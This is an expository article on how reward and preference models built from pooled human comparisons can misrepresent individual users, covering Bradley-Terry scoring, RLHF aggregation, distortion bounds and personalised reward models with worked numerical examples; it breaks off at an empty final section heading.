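# Can models of average preferences capture what one person wants?

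## What preference models infer and what one person intends

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options people, or one person, would prefer. Developers of AI assistants fit such models to judgements from many people and use them to shape how an assistant answers everybody. But the assistant works for one person at a time, and that person may want something most people don't. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an image of a family having breakfast. The request leaves open what the family is eating and what kind of wood the table is made of. Most people who make this request probably care more about the food and the faces, so a picture based on the usual preferences will get those right and give the table little attention. If this user is making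 an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table matters most and that picture is wrong for them, even though it may reflect a good estimate of what people who make the request tend to want.

Value learning is the wider project of having an AI system infer what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. Most current value learning starts from comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

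An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The dataset contains many thousands of these comparisons, each with the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert explains that this method is used because people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

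A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is a preference model, usually a neural network, that gives each output a number r, and the standard link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 50%. If A's score is 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

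The formula contains no term for who is choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the model's assumptions, along with transitivity and the idea that one number can represent a preference. If 73 of 100 annotators would always choose A and the other 27 would always choose B, A's fitted lead over B is 1. The lead would also be 1 if each of the 100 had a 73% chance of choosing A. The model treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared ranking, and a reward model trained on their pooled choices can fail to serve those people even on average.

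There is also some doubt about what annotators are reporting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they judge under instructions and time pressure, and may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators typically judge how well a response meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than state what they themselves would want as users. On this view, a reward score estimates how a pool of people following particular instructions would grade an answer. That estimate is useful, but it is not a close measure of what the person with the furniture catalogue wants.

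### Average, type, person and occasion

A prediction of someone's wishes can aim at any of four targets. The population average is what people in general prefer. The preference of a type is what a system infers a person wants from a group or profile they belong to (demographic, statistical or learned), such as furniture retailers. Standing preferences are what this person likes across many occasions. Individual intent is what this person wants or means to do in this situation, and they may revise it. For example, the retailer might come back on Saturday and ask for a family breakfast again in the same words, but this time for a child's birthday card. Type and standing preferences would then both wrongly point to the table.

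Some data exist on how far apart these targets are. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how 1,052 American adults had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of opinions and circumstances. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A language model was right 60.4% of the time when given each person's demographics, and 72.8% when given a two-hour interview and other survey answers from the same person. Demographics therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point over the most common answer, and the person's own answers improved it by about twelve more.

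A survey, however, contains no request that a model could misread, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a better source on how standing preferences relate to intent. In that study, 87 people judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, the same language model wrote one answer with access to memories about the user and one without. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%, and the rest were ties. When the researchers told the model to use personal context wherever it could, the split was 34.6% to 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the memories changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't represent everyday use, but in these comparisons knowing more about the person did not reliably help. The researchers describe a user who once asked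 for explanations tailored to their profession and now wants a general overview of a topic. The user did express that earlier preference, but applying it here makes the answer narrower than the request called for.

### Unspoken, torn, or still changing

Three features of a person's wishes are particularly easy to lose when a system infers those wishes from other people's or from a record of the past.

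People can't always say what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, describe a beginner who asks for hiking boots and gives a size, a price and a colour. This person may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which ground is safe to walk on. In a milder case from *AcCoRD* (2026), a runner knows their shoe size but doesn't mention it until the agent asks.

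A person can be conflicted about what they want. For example, someone might ask for help replying to a job offer that pays more but would take them far from their ageing parents. If the person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent such a gap. The closest they come is a tie, but a small increase in salary would then put the job slightly ahead, even though the person may be exactly as torn as before.

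People can also revise their intentions. A couple plan a week by the sea, read about the villages inland, and decide to go to the mountains instead. Their first plan was not a mistake, and the record of it was accurate. People also deliberately change what they value, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better.

### Three kinds of limit

When a system fails to capture something a person wants, the remedy depends on why it failed. The failure is a *practical limit* if more or better data about the person, or a better model, would remove it. Researchers can test for this by adding the data or changing the model, then checking whether the model makes fewer errors on choices not used to fit it. The rise from 60.4% to 72.8% in the survey predictions shows that a good part of what demographics missed was a practical limit.

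An *evidential limit* is a loss that no amount of data of the given kind removes, because different wishes would produce the same data. For example, if each of the 73 and 27 annotators answers once, a group divided between firm preferences and a group whose members all waver equally leave the same record, and adding more annotators would not distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) instead uses repeated answers from the same person to the same comparison, which show how firm that person's preference is.

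Even one person's behaviour can fit different preferences. Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls this the inversion problem and gives the example of peer review, where a long, detailed report may come from expertise or from having a free afternoon. A plateau in accuracy doesn't show that the limit lies in the evidence, because a poor model's accuracy also levels off. The convincing evidence is a demonstration that two different wishes would leave the same record.

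A *constitutive limit* is a loss that arises because the person has no settled wish until they form one. It is the hardest to establish because, from outside, someone who discovers what they wanted all along looks much like someone who makes up their mind on the spot. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features in a simulated search for a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People who asked for examples stated a preference after seeing them in 85% of cases, and those who asked for explanations did so in 75%.

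That establishes that many people cannot answer until they have learned something, but not whether they already had the wish. In the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this study, the simulated shopper has a fixed target item from the start and only becomes more aware of its features. The benchmark therefore simulates discovering a preference, although it calls this construction. The formal model in *DiscoverLLM* (2026) also covers the discovery of latent intents, but the paper acknowledges that real users may have no initial direction and build their intents during the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over the result.

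An experiment could test whether examples help people discover what they want or shape what they want. Researchers would randomly assign similar people to see different examples before asking them what they want. If their answers converge once everyone has seen all the examples, the examples were helping them discover an existing preference. If they end up wanting different things, stand by those wishes later, and no further information brings them to agree, they probably had no settled preference for a model to predict.

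### Why data about other people help

Population data is still a good guide when a system knows little about someone. Partial pooling determines how much to rely on it, by estimating one person's value as a weighted average of that person's data and the population's. A University of Toronto lecture gives an example using measurements from counties. The estimate for a county with two measurements should rely heavily on the overall mean, while the estimate for a county with thirty should rely mostly on its own data. *Hierarchical Linear Models* (Vasishth, 2018) gives the weights as precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance.

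Take a scale from 0 to 100 for how much detail someone likes in an answer. The population mean is 50, with a standard deviation of 10 between people. A single answer from one person is noisy, with a standard deviation of 20. The population then has a precision of 1/100 and n answers have a precision of n/400, so the weight on the person's own answers is

(n/400) / (n/400 + 1/100) = n / (n + 4)

For someone whose answers average 80, the estimate moves like this:

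| Answers so far | Weight on own answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 65 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 77 |

For a person who said 80, 56 is the best estimate across the population. With one answer per person, taking each answer at face value gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20 points. Ignoring the answers and guessing the population average of 50 for everyone reduces the error to 10, and the weighted average of the two reduces it to about 9.

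Pooling makes estimates less accurate for people with unusual preferences. If someone's true value is 80, the pooled estimate after one answer is off by about 24 points, compared with 20 for the raw answer. Pooling does better for more than 98 people in 100 and worse for the few at the extremes, whose wishes the average describes least well. This is a practical limit, since their extra error shrinks as they answer more questions.

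If a person's value moves from 80 to 20 halfway through 36 answers, the answers average 50. The estimate is also 50, which makes the person look exactly average. The calculated uncertainty has dropped to about 3 points, even though the person never held a value of 50. Another 36 answers at the new level bring the estimate down only to 36, whereas using just the 18 answers since the move would have given about 25 right away. The error comes from assuming that the person has one fixed value. A model that allows for change would fix it, so this is still a practical limit by the definition above.

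The problem becomes one of evidence if the system stores only a running average. Suppose one person consistently answers 50, another switches from 80 to 20 halfway through the record, and a third is torn between the two, answering 80 half the time and 20 the other half. All three would average 50, however long the record was, so the system couldn't tell them apart. Storing each answer with its date would distinguish them.

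### How accurate a prediction can look

People do not always agree with themselves, which limits how well any model of them can score. Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's answers match their own later answers to the same questions. In the survey study by Park and colleagues, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 people repeat a set of decision problems and purchase choices after some weeks and found an average of 81.7%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. The only figure here for judgements of AI answers is lower and comes from ten people, who returned to the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better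 and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

A model can't predict the part of an answer that is noise. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, added random noise to well-measured traits and then predicted those traits from brain scans. When reliability fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, the share of variation their models could explain roughly halved. Larger samples helped much less when reliability was only moderate.

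A model can score slightly above the retest figure, though. If someone picks A over B nine times in ten, independently each time, two of their answers will match 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts A will be right 90% of the time. The model does better because its prediction is fixed, while both answers in a retest can vary. For correlations, the usual correction is to take the square root of the reliability, as *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* does, so a reliability of 0.64 allows a correlation of up to 0.8.

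Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure, which measures how consistently people repeat their own answers. This ratio also needs careful interpretation. On the survey data, the best prompted model scores 92%, but guessing the most common answer for everyone already scores 75%.

The ceiling also doesn't explain why people disagree with themselves. Park and colleagues mention measurement error, uncertainty in the respondent and real drift in the thing measured, which correspond to quite different losses. Retesting at several intervals would help distinguish them. Disagreement that is as large after three days as after three months suggests noise or the lack of a settled view, while disagreement that grows with the interval suggests that people are changing their minds.

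## One reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons

To build a standard reward model, a developer usually has one annotator judge each pair of answers once. The developer then drops the annotators' identities, pools the comparisons and fits a single score to them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable. The resulting score describes what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical user". That user won't want what every real user wants, and pooled comparisons don't reliably produce even a good average of real users' preferences.

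### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose an assistant can give answer y1 or answer y2. For 60% of users y1 is better by 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and for the other 40% y2 is better by 6. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so y2 is the better answer on average. The comparisons come out the other way. Users with a gap of 2 pick y1 88% of the time, and users with a gap of 6 the other way pick it 0.25% of the time, so the share of comparisons that y1 wins is

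0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.53

The reward model predicts 53% for y1 when it scores y1 higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. An assistant trained on that score will lean towards y1, even though y1 is the worse answer on average.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Someone who prefers y2 by 6 already picks it nearly every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If the gap for the 40% were ten times as large, y1's share of wins would fall only from 52.9% to 52.8%.

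A population of identical, nearly indifferent users who all preferred y1 by 0.12 would also choose y1 53% of the time. As in the earlier example of 73 and 27 annotators, more anonymous comparisons would not distinguish the two populations. Choosing y1 is right for the nearly indifferent users, though it matters little to them, but in the split population it is a mistake that leaves 40% of users much worse off.

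The example assumes that a gap of 6 means the same thing for everybody. Strictly, a Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently someone chooses, and a person might pick the same typeface 399 times out of 400 without caring much about typefaces. Most of the work below assumes that all annotators are equally noisy, so that consistency can stand in for strength of preference. Its conclusions about "the average" depend on that assumption.

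### A ranking by win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they had in mind. The paper describes a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

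Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Training adjusts each answer's score until no small change improves the fit. With the logistic formula, this happens when the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equals its observed win rate, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

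That ranking is often fine. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that it matches the ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. When some answers divide people more than others do, the two rankings can differ, and no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

Borda counts tend to favour compromises. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups who want summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, while medium ones have an average value of 1. But medium summaries get the top score because they win 50.3% of their comparisons against either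 long or short ones.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one mediocre answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the two better ones, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. To see how common this is, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups valued each option, and varied how often each option would come up as an alternative. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. The ranking stayed the same for the other four-fifths of the questions, but a survey question has far fewer options than an assistant has possible answers. Halpern and colleagues add that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as another alternative, which can shift the scores of unrelated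 answers.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model, so a 53% majority for y1 counts as a win. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ranking then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many alternatives an answer beats by majority. The choice of preprocessing thus affects whose wishes prevail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects the idea that pooling recovers a neutral "human preference", because the score also reflects how the developer sampled, labelled and fitted the data.

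### How much worse than the best average

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as distortion, which is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. They put each user's utilities between 0 and 1 and multiply them by β to get the Bradley-Terry scale, so β is the largest gap a user can have between two answers on that scale. In the 60/40 example, β is 6. If each user's less-liked answer has utility 0, the average utility is 0.2 for y1 and 0.4 for y2, so the distortion is 2.

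Their bounds cover RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Nash learning. DPO trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, and Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. In practice, developers also keep the trained assistant close to the model they started from, which changes the results. The figures are worst cases over all possible populations.

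| Method | Free to choose any answer | Kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

For β = 6 the bottom row is about 3, so no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about a third of the best achievable average. The proof uses a more extreme version of the 60/40 case, in which a small minority badly wants one answer and the majority very slightly prefers all the others. Gölz and colleagues balance the two groups so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The data then don't show which answer the minority wants, and any method can only pick at random.

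*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces RLHF's exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and the answers that the starting model tends to produce. Haghtalab co-authored both papers. When the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee available. When they differ, the loss grows roughly in proportion to β times the size of the mismatch (measured on a log scale). The paper's lay summary concludes that a matched RLHF model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, though the general bound is weaker because it still grows with β. The exponential loss is a practical limit, since developers can largely avoid it by collecting comparisons between outputs of the model they are about to train.

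### Repairs that keep the data anonymous

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a spread of scores instead of a single number. They tried it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but they didn't include these labels in the model's input. In one version of the method, the text of an answer explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness judgements and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness judgements. With both, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected that the model lacked information that affected the judgements.

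They then scored each answer near the bottom of its spread, which penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on another. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response on 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training). Cautious scores from another version of the method lowered this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. These scores are useful for safety, but they don't show which user wants which answer. From the 60/40 pair alone, the method also couldn't distinguish a wide spread from a small difference in means, because either can produce 53%.

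Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover people's average preferences by changing how the model is fitted to the data. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the usual method computes a weighted average that gives the least weight to the people who choose most consistently. Their sign estimator fits the model to which option the majority chose, regardless of the majority's size. This ranks the options correctly if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.

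Aouad and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated people, built from the survey answers in *Twin-2K-500*, and 43,834 pairs of answers. They represented each person's preferences as a direction in a space of text features and measured the angle between the fitted direction and the true average. The sign estimator reduced this angle from 63° to 41°, and reduced the share of pairs on which the fitted model and the true average disagreed from 12–13% to about 8%. The researchers had not made these preferences symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. It would still fail on the 60/40 pair, where preferences are not symmetric around the average of −1.2, since 60% of users are 3.2 above it and 40% are 4.8 below. The sign estimator would choose y1 because most users prefer it.

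Another possibility is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model of decision-making from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people with strong preferences decide faster. Applied to the 60/40 example, the model predicts that the 40% would take about a third as long as someone with no preference, and the 60% about three quarters as long. Everyone in the lukewarm population would be slow. The two populations would still produce the same 53%, but their response times would differ.

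Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and response times together can recover the average preference even if each anonymous person chooses only once. They tested the method on real people choosing between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Standard datasets for training assistants don't yet include response times. The method also assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold. An annotator may be slow because they are cautious or because the answers are long, and the paper discusses adjustments for both. Still, the result shows that the original limit was narrow, since response times might separate the two populations even though more choices of the same kind can't.

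### What a second judgement from the same person buys

Knowing which judgements came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues found that two judgements per annotator are enough to estimate how much preferences vary between people, and that this estimate can be used to correct DPO approximately. They recover the average exactly by using a much richer dataset, in which every type of user judges every pair.

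Their exact method keeps only the comparisons on which a whole panel agrees. The odds that a Bradley-Terry chooser picks y1 are the exponential of that person's gap, and odds multiply across people who choose independently, so the odds of a unanimous choice depend on the sum of the panel's gaps. For a panel of three people from the 60% and two from the 40%, that sum is 3 × 2 − 2 × 6 = −6. Unanimous panels therefore favour y2 by about 400 to 1, which is the right order, but only about one panel in 600 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss function of this sort that finds the right average must discard every disagreement.

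They also fine-tuned a language model on judgements from three simulated types, who liked long, short or medium responses. Reward models trained on ordinary pooled judgements did fairly well, agreeing with the true average in 89.6% of test cases. Training on unanimous verdicts raised this modestly, to 93.9%. A developer who can pay for extra models and knows each annotator's type could waste less data by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

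### The case for personal preferences, and against

The average is also only one possible target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists subgroup, personal and robust alternatives, but does not settle when sparse, conflicting comparisons are enough to identify them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for the personal target. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a pooled model learns to be direct, and someone in the minority on directness, formality and detail gets a poor fit on all three. Gârbacea sees this disagreement as information about what different people need, which averaging discards. The paper cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. But higher benchmark scores don't always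 mean that users like the answers more. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, people did not prefer the answers that drew on memories about them.

One objection Gârbacea considers is that pooled models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. She replies that these users have never seen the alternative, and that overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how large that minority is.

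A harder objection is that if everyone's assistant behaves differently, it is much less clear what an auditor should test or what standard a regulator should hold a company to. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, in which tone, length, format and technical level adapt to the user while factual accuracy and protections against harm stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards such as transparency and user control. This answers the objection well for tone and length, but people also disagree about where the bounds should lie, so the developer still has to combine conflicting judgements into one rule for everyone. Gârbacea suggests that open deliberation could make the bounds legitimate, but that is a political procedure, which a reward model cannot supply.

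The strongest objection is about manipulation. A system that models someone's values, fears and habits of thought could predict which appeal would persuade them, and could gradually shift their preferences towards whatever is profitable. Gârbacea replies that pooled models also manipulate people, by making them more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models was associated with nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That is a good reason to worry about pooled models, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a model of the average user can't exploit one person's particular weakness. Gârbacea also accepts that personalised persuasion could be far more precise than advertising. Much therefore depends on the proposed safeguards, which include letting users see, correct and delete their profiles and having testers try to turn personalisation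 against users. Gârbacea also warns that an assistant that fits someone's current values too closely may give them fewer reasons to reconsider those values.

### Whom annotators speak for

All of this treats a comparison as a statement of what the annotator wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator might have, none of which is simply to choose what they want for themselves.

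In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the evidence model, annotators help designers find out a fact or what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work here, because the company let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. In the authority model, annotators have the authority to decide because they represent the public, so developers need to choose them at random or as a representative sample, and should not overrule them for disagreeing.

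A 60/40 split means something different in each case. If the annotators are standing in for the designers, the 40% have probably misread the instructions. If the question is whether a medicine's dosage is correct, the 40% may be wrong, and counting how strongly they feel would make the answer worse. If the question is whether people find a word offensive, the developer should keep the split as a percentage, because it is the answer. If the annotators are legislating, majority rule may be a fair way to decide even when the losing side cares more. Average utility, which the repairs above try to recover, is therefore the right target only for some questions.

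Instructions often don't specify the annotator's role. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Different annotators probably made different choices, so the reward model averaged answers to different questions. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each.

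Coyne would mostly leave an assistant's tone to its designers, since there is no correct tone and the product is theirs, while Gârbacea lists tone among the things most clearly suitable for personalisation. The two positions are compatible if designers choose the default tone and users can change it. But then designers and users would have little reason to follow the annotators' pooled taste in tone.

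### What identities would recover

Some of these losses would disappear if developers recorded who made each judgement and each annotator judged more than one pair. Developers could then distinguish a population split between opposing preferences from one whose members are all nearly indifferent. If they also fitted a separate reward model to each person, the order of the scores would no longer depend on which alternatives are in the data, provided that the person chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The alternatives would still affect win rates.

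Developers could recover only part of the average. They could estimate each annotator's gaps and average them, but the gaps would still measure how consistently each person chooses. If one person is steady about trivial things and another wavers over something that matters a great deal to them, their choices alone won't put the two on a common scale, no matter how many they make.

Even a correct average would leave a loss, because everyone would still get the same answer. In the 60/40 example, if each user's less-liked answer counts as 0 on the Bradley-Terry scale, giving everyone y1 yields an average of 1.2, giving everyone y2 yields 2.4, and giving each user the answer they prefer yields 3.6. Correcting the average therefore recovers half of what the pooled model lost. To recover the other half, the assistant has to know which kind of user is asking.

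A developer can't learn what a new user wants from the annotators' identities alone, because that user is usually not one of the annotators. The developer also needs some link between the user and the people in the data, such as a few judgements from the user or a guess based on what type of user they are.

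## Personalised reward models that describe a person as a mix of shared traits

The most common personalised reward models link a new user to the people in the data by describing everybody with the same short list of traits. For user i, the reward for answer a to prompt x is

r_i(x, a) = λ_i · φ(x, a)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of features, which are numbers that describe the answer, such as its formality and length. The weights λ_i, one per feature, represent how much user i likes or dislikes each feature. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The developer trains a neural network on everyone's comparisons to compute φ, so only the weights are specific to the user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) argues that the shared part should be large and the personal part small, because there is plenty of data from the whole population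 but little from a new user.

Developers rarely choose the features. Training finds the numbers that best predict people's choices, and these may not match any trait with a name. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that if nothing restricts the weights, a developer could blend the features into different ones, adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. The examples below therefore simplify by using formality and length as features.

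### Fitting a new user from three comparisons

Suppose φ has two features, formality and length, and the average user has weights of 0 and 1. This average user doesn't care about formality and likes longer answers. A new user then makes three choices:

| Preferred answer, compared with the rejected one | Difference in (formality, length) | Probability under average weights |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more formal, one unit shorter | (1, −1) | 27% |
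| One unit more formal, same length | (1, 0) | 50% |
| Same formality, one unit shorter | (0, −1) | 27% |

The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with λ · (difference in features) as the gap between the two scores. To fit the user, the system keeps φ fixed and adjusts the two weights to make the three choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression, which *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses for new users. The paper's method, PReF, chooses which comparisons to show a new user based on how uncertain the current estimate is, so that each answer is informative.

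Three choices are too few to determine the weights on their own. Weights of 10 and −10 make all three choices almost certain, and weights of 20 and −20 make them more certain still, so no finite weights fit best. One solution is to penalise weights for their distance from the average user's. If the penalty is half the squared distance, the best fit is 0.69 for formality and 0.11 for length. If one answer in a new pair is two units more formal and one unit shorter than the other, the average weights give a 27% chance that the user prefers it, and the fitted weights give 78%.

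The penalty does the same job as partial pooling, and its influence fades as the user makes more choices.

### Prototypes, base rewards and bell curves

Several methods fit this scheme but differ in what they count as a feature or how they find the weights. PAL describes each user as a mix of prototype users, so the features are roughly the scores each prototype would give an answer, and the weights are the proportions of the mix. *LoRe* (2025), a low-rank reward model, learns a small set of base reward functions and gives each user non-negative weights that add up to 1. *FaST* (2025) scores each feature with its own frozen reward model and learns only the user's weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model's parameters for each user, but only along directions that all users share.

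If a model has only one base reward and doesn't allow negative weights, it can't represent a person who dislikes what others like. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on a simulated population in which users often wanted opposite things. With one base reward, *LoRe* predicted their choices 51% of the time, about chance, while a version that allowed negative weights reached 89%. Adding a second base reward brought *LoRe* up to the same level.

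Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the list of weights with a probability distribution. An encoder network uses a user's comparisons to produce a range of likely descriptions of that user, which the reward model takes as an extra input. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) notes that VPL can collapse when feedback is sparse. The description then carries almost no information about the user.

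Their own method keeps the weights but represents both the user and the base preferences as bell curves in a shared space. It combines the bell curves from each of the user's comparisons, counting narrower ones for more, and gives more weight to the base preferences closest to the result. If the base rewards rank a pair differently, the predicted probability that the user prefers one over the other moves towards 50%. A new user's weights don't have to be fitted by trial and error, so computing them takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with the 83 to 114 milliseconds that Lee and colleagues measured for PAL, *LoRe* and PReF.

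Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead try to improve the weights each user starts with. During training, their system adapts the weights to some of one user's comparisons, tests them on the rest, and then changes the starting weights and the shared features so that the next adaptation goes better. Users who are hard to fit count for more during training, which should help people with unusual tastes. After training, though, a new user's comparisons can still change only the weights.

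### A user who wants something else

Suppose the new user listens to answers through a screen reader, which makes tables hard to follow. Their true weights are 1 for formality, 0 for length and 3 for having no table. Nobody else in the data minded tables, so φ still contains only formality and length.

If two answers are equally formal and equally long but only one has a table, the user picks the one without it 95% of the time. The model's features are identical for both answers, so whatever the weights, it gives them the same score and predicts 50%.

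The missing feature also distorts the weights on the other two. In pairs where one answer is a unit more formal and the table is randomly assigned to one of the two, the user picks the more formal answer 98% of the time when it lacks the table and 12% of the time when it has it, which averages 55%. The fitted weight on formality is therefore ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, although the true weight is 1. The standard error is about 0.6 after 10 comparisons, 0.06 after 1,000 and 0.006 after 100,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. The model's accuracy on these pairs never rises above 55%, while a model with the third feature could reach 93%.

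A reward model can also predict a user's choices well for the wrong reason. Tables tend to make answers longer. Suppose the answer with the table is longer in 80% of pairs, and the two answers are equally formal. The user will then pick the shorter answer 77% of the time, and the fitted weight on length will be about −1.2. An accuracy of 77% would normally count as good personalisation. But an assistant trained on this reward will write curt answers for someone who doesn't mind long ones, and the reward model will still rate a short table above a longer paragraph.

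More comparisons from this user can't reduce the error while φ stays fixed. But a developer could retrain φ with this user's comparisons included, since the text of the answers shows which ones have tables, so the limit is a practical one. Retraining for one person takes much more data than fitting two weights, because the network has to learn that tables matter, out of thousands of possible features. If the training data had included a few hundred other people who use screen readers, φ would probably have represented tables already, and a few comparisons would have been enough.

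If the system stores the formality and length of each answer but discards the text, the limit becomes a lack of evidence. In the coin-toss pairs, this user's record would look just like that of someone who mildly prefers formality and has no opinion about tables.

*P-GenRM* criticises existing methods for reducing preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of criteria. It instead turns a user's preference signals into structured chains of evaluation. This could also help a user who wants formal emails at work and casual ones at home, because a single weight on formality would be a compromise between the two.

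### How varied the other users have to be

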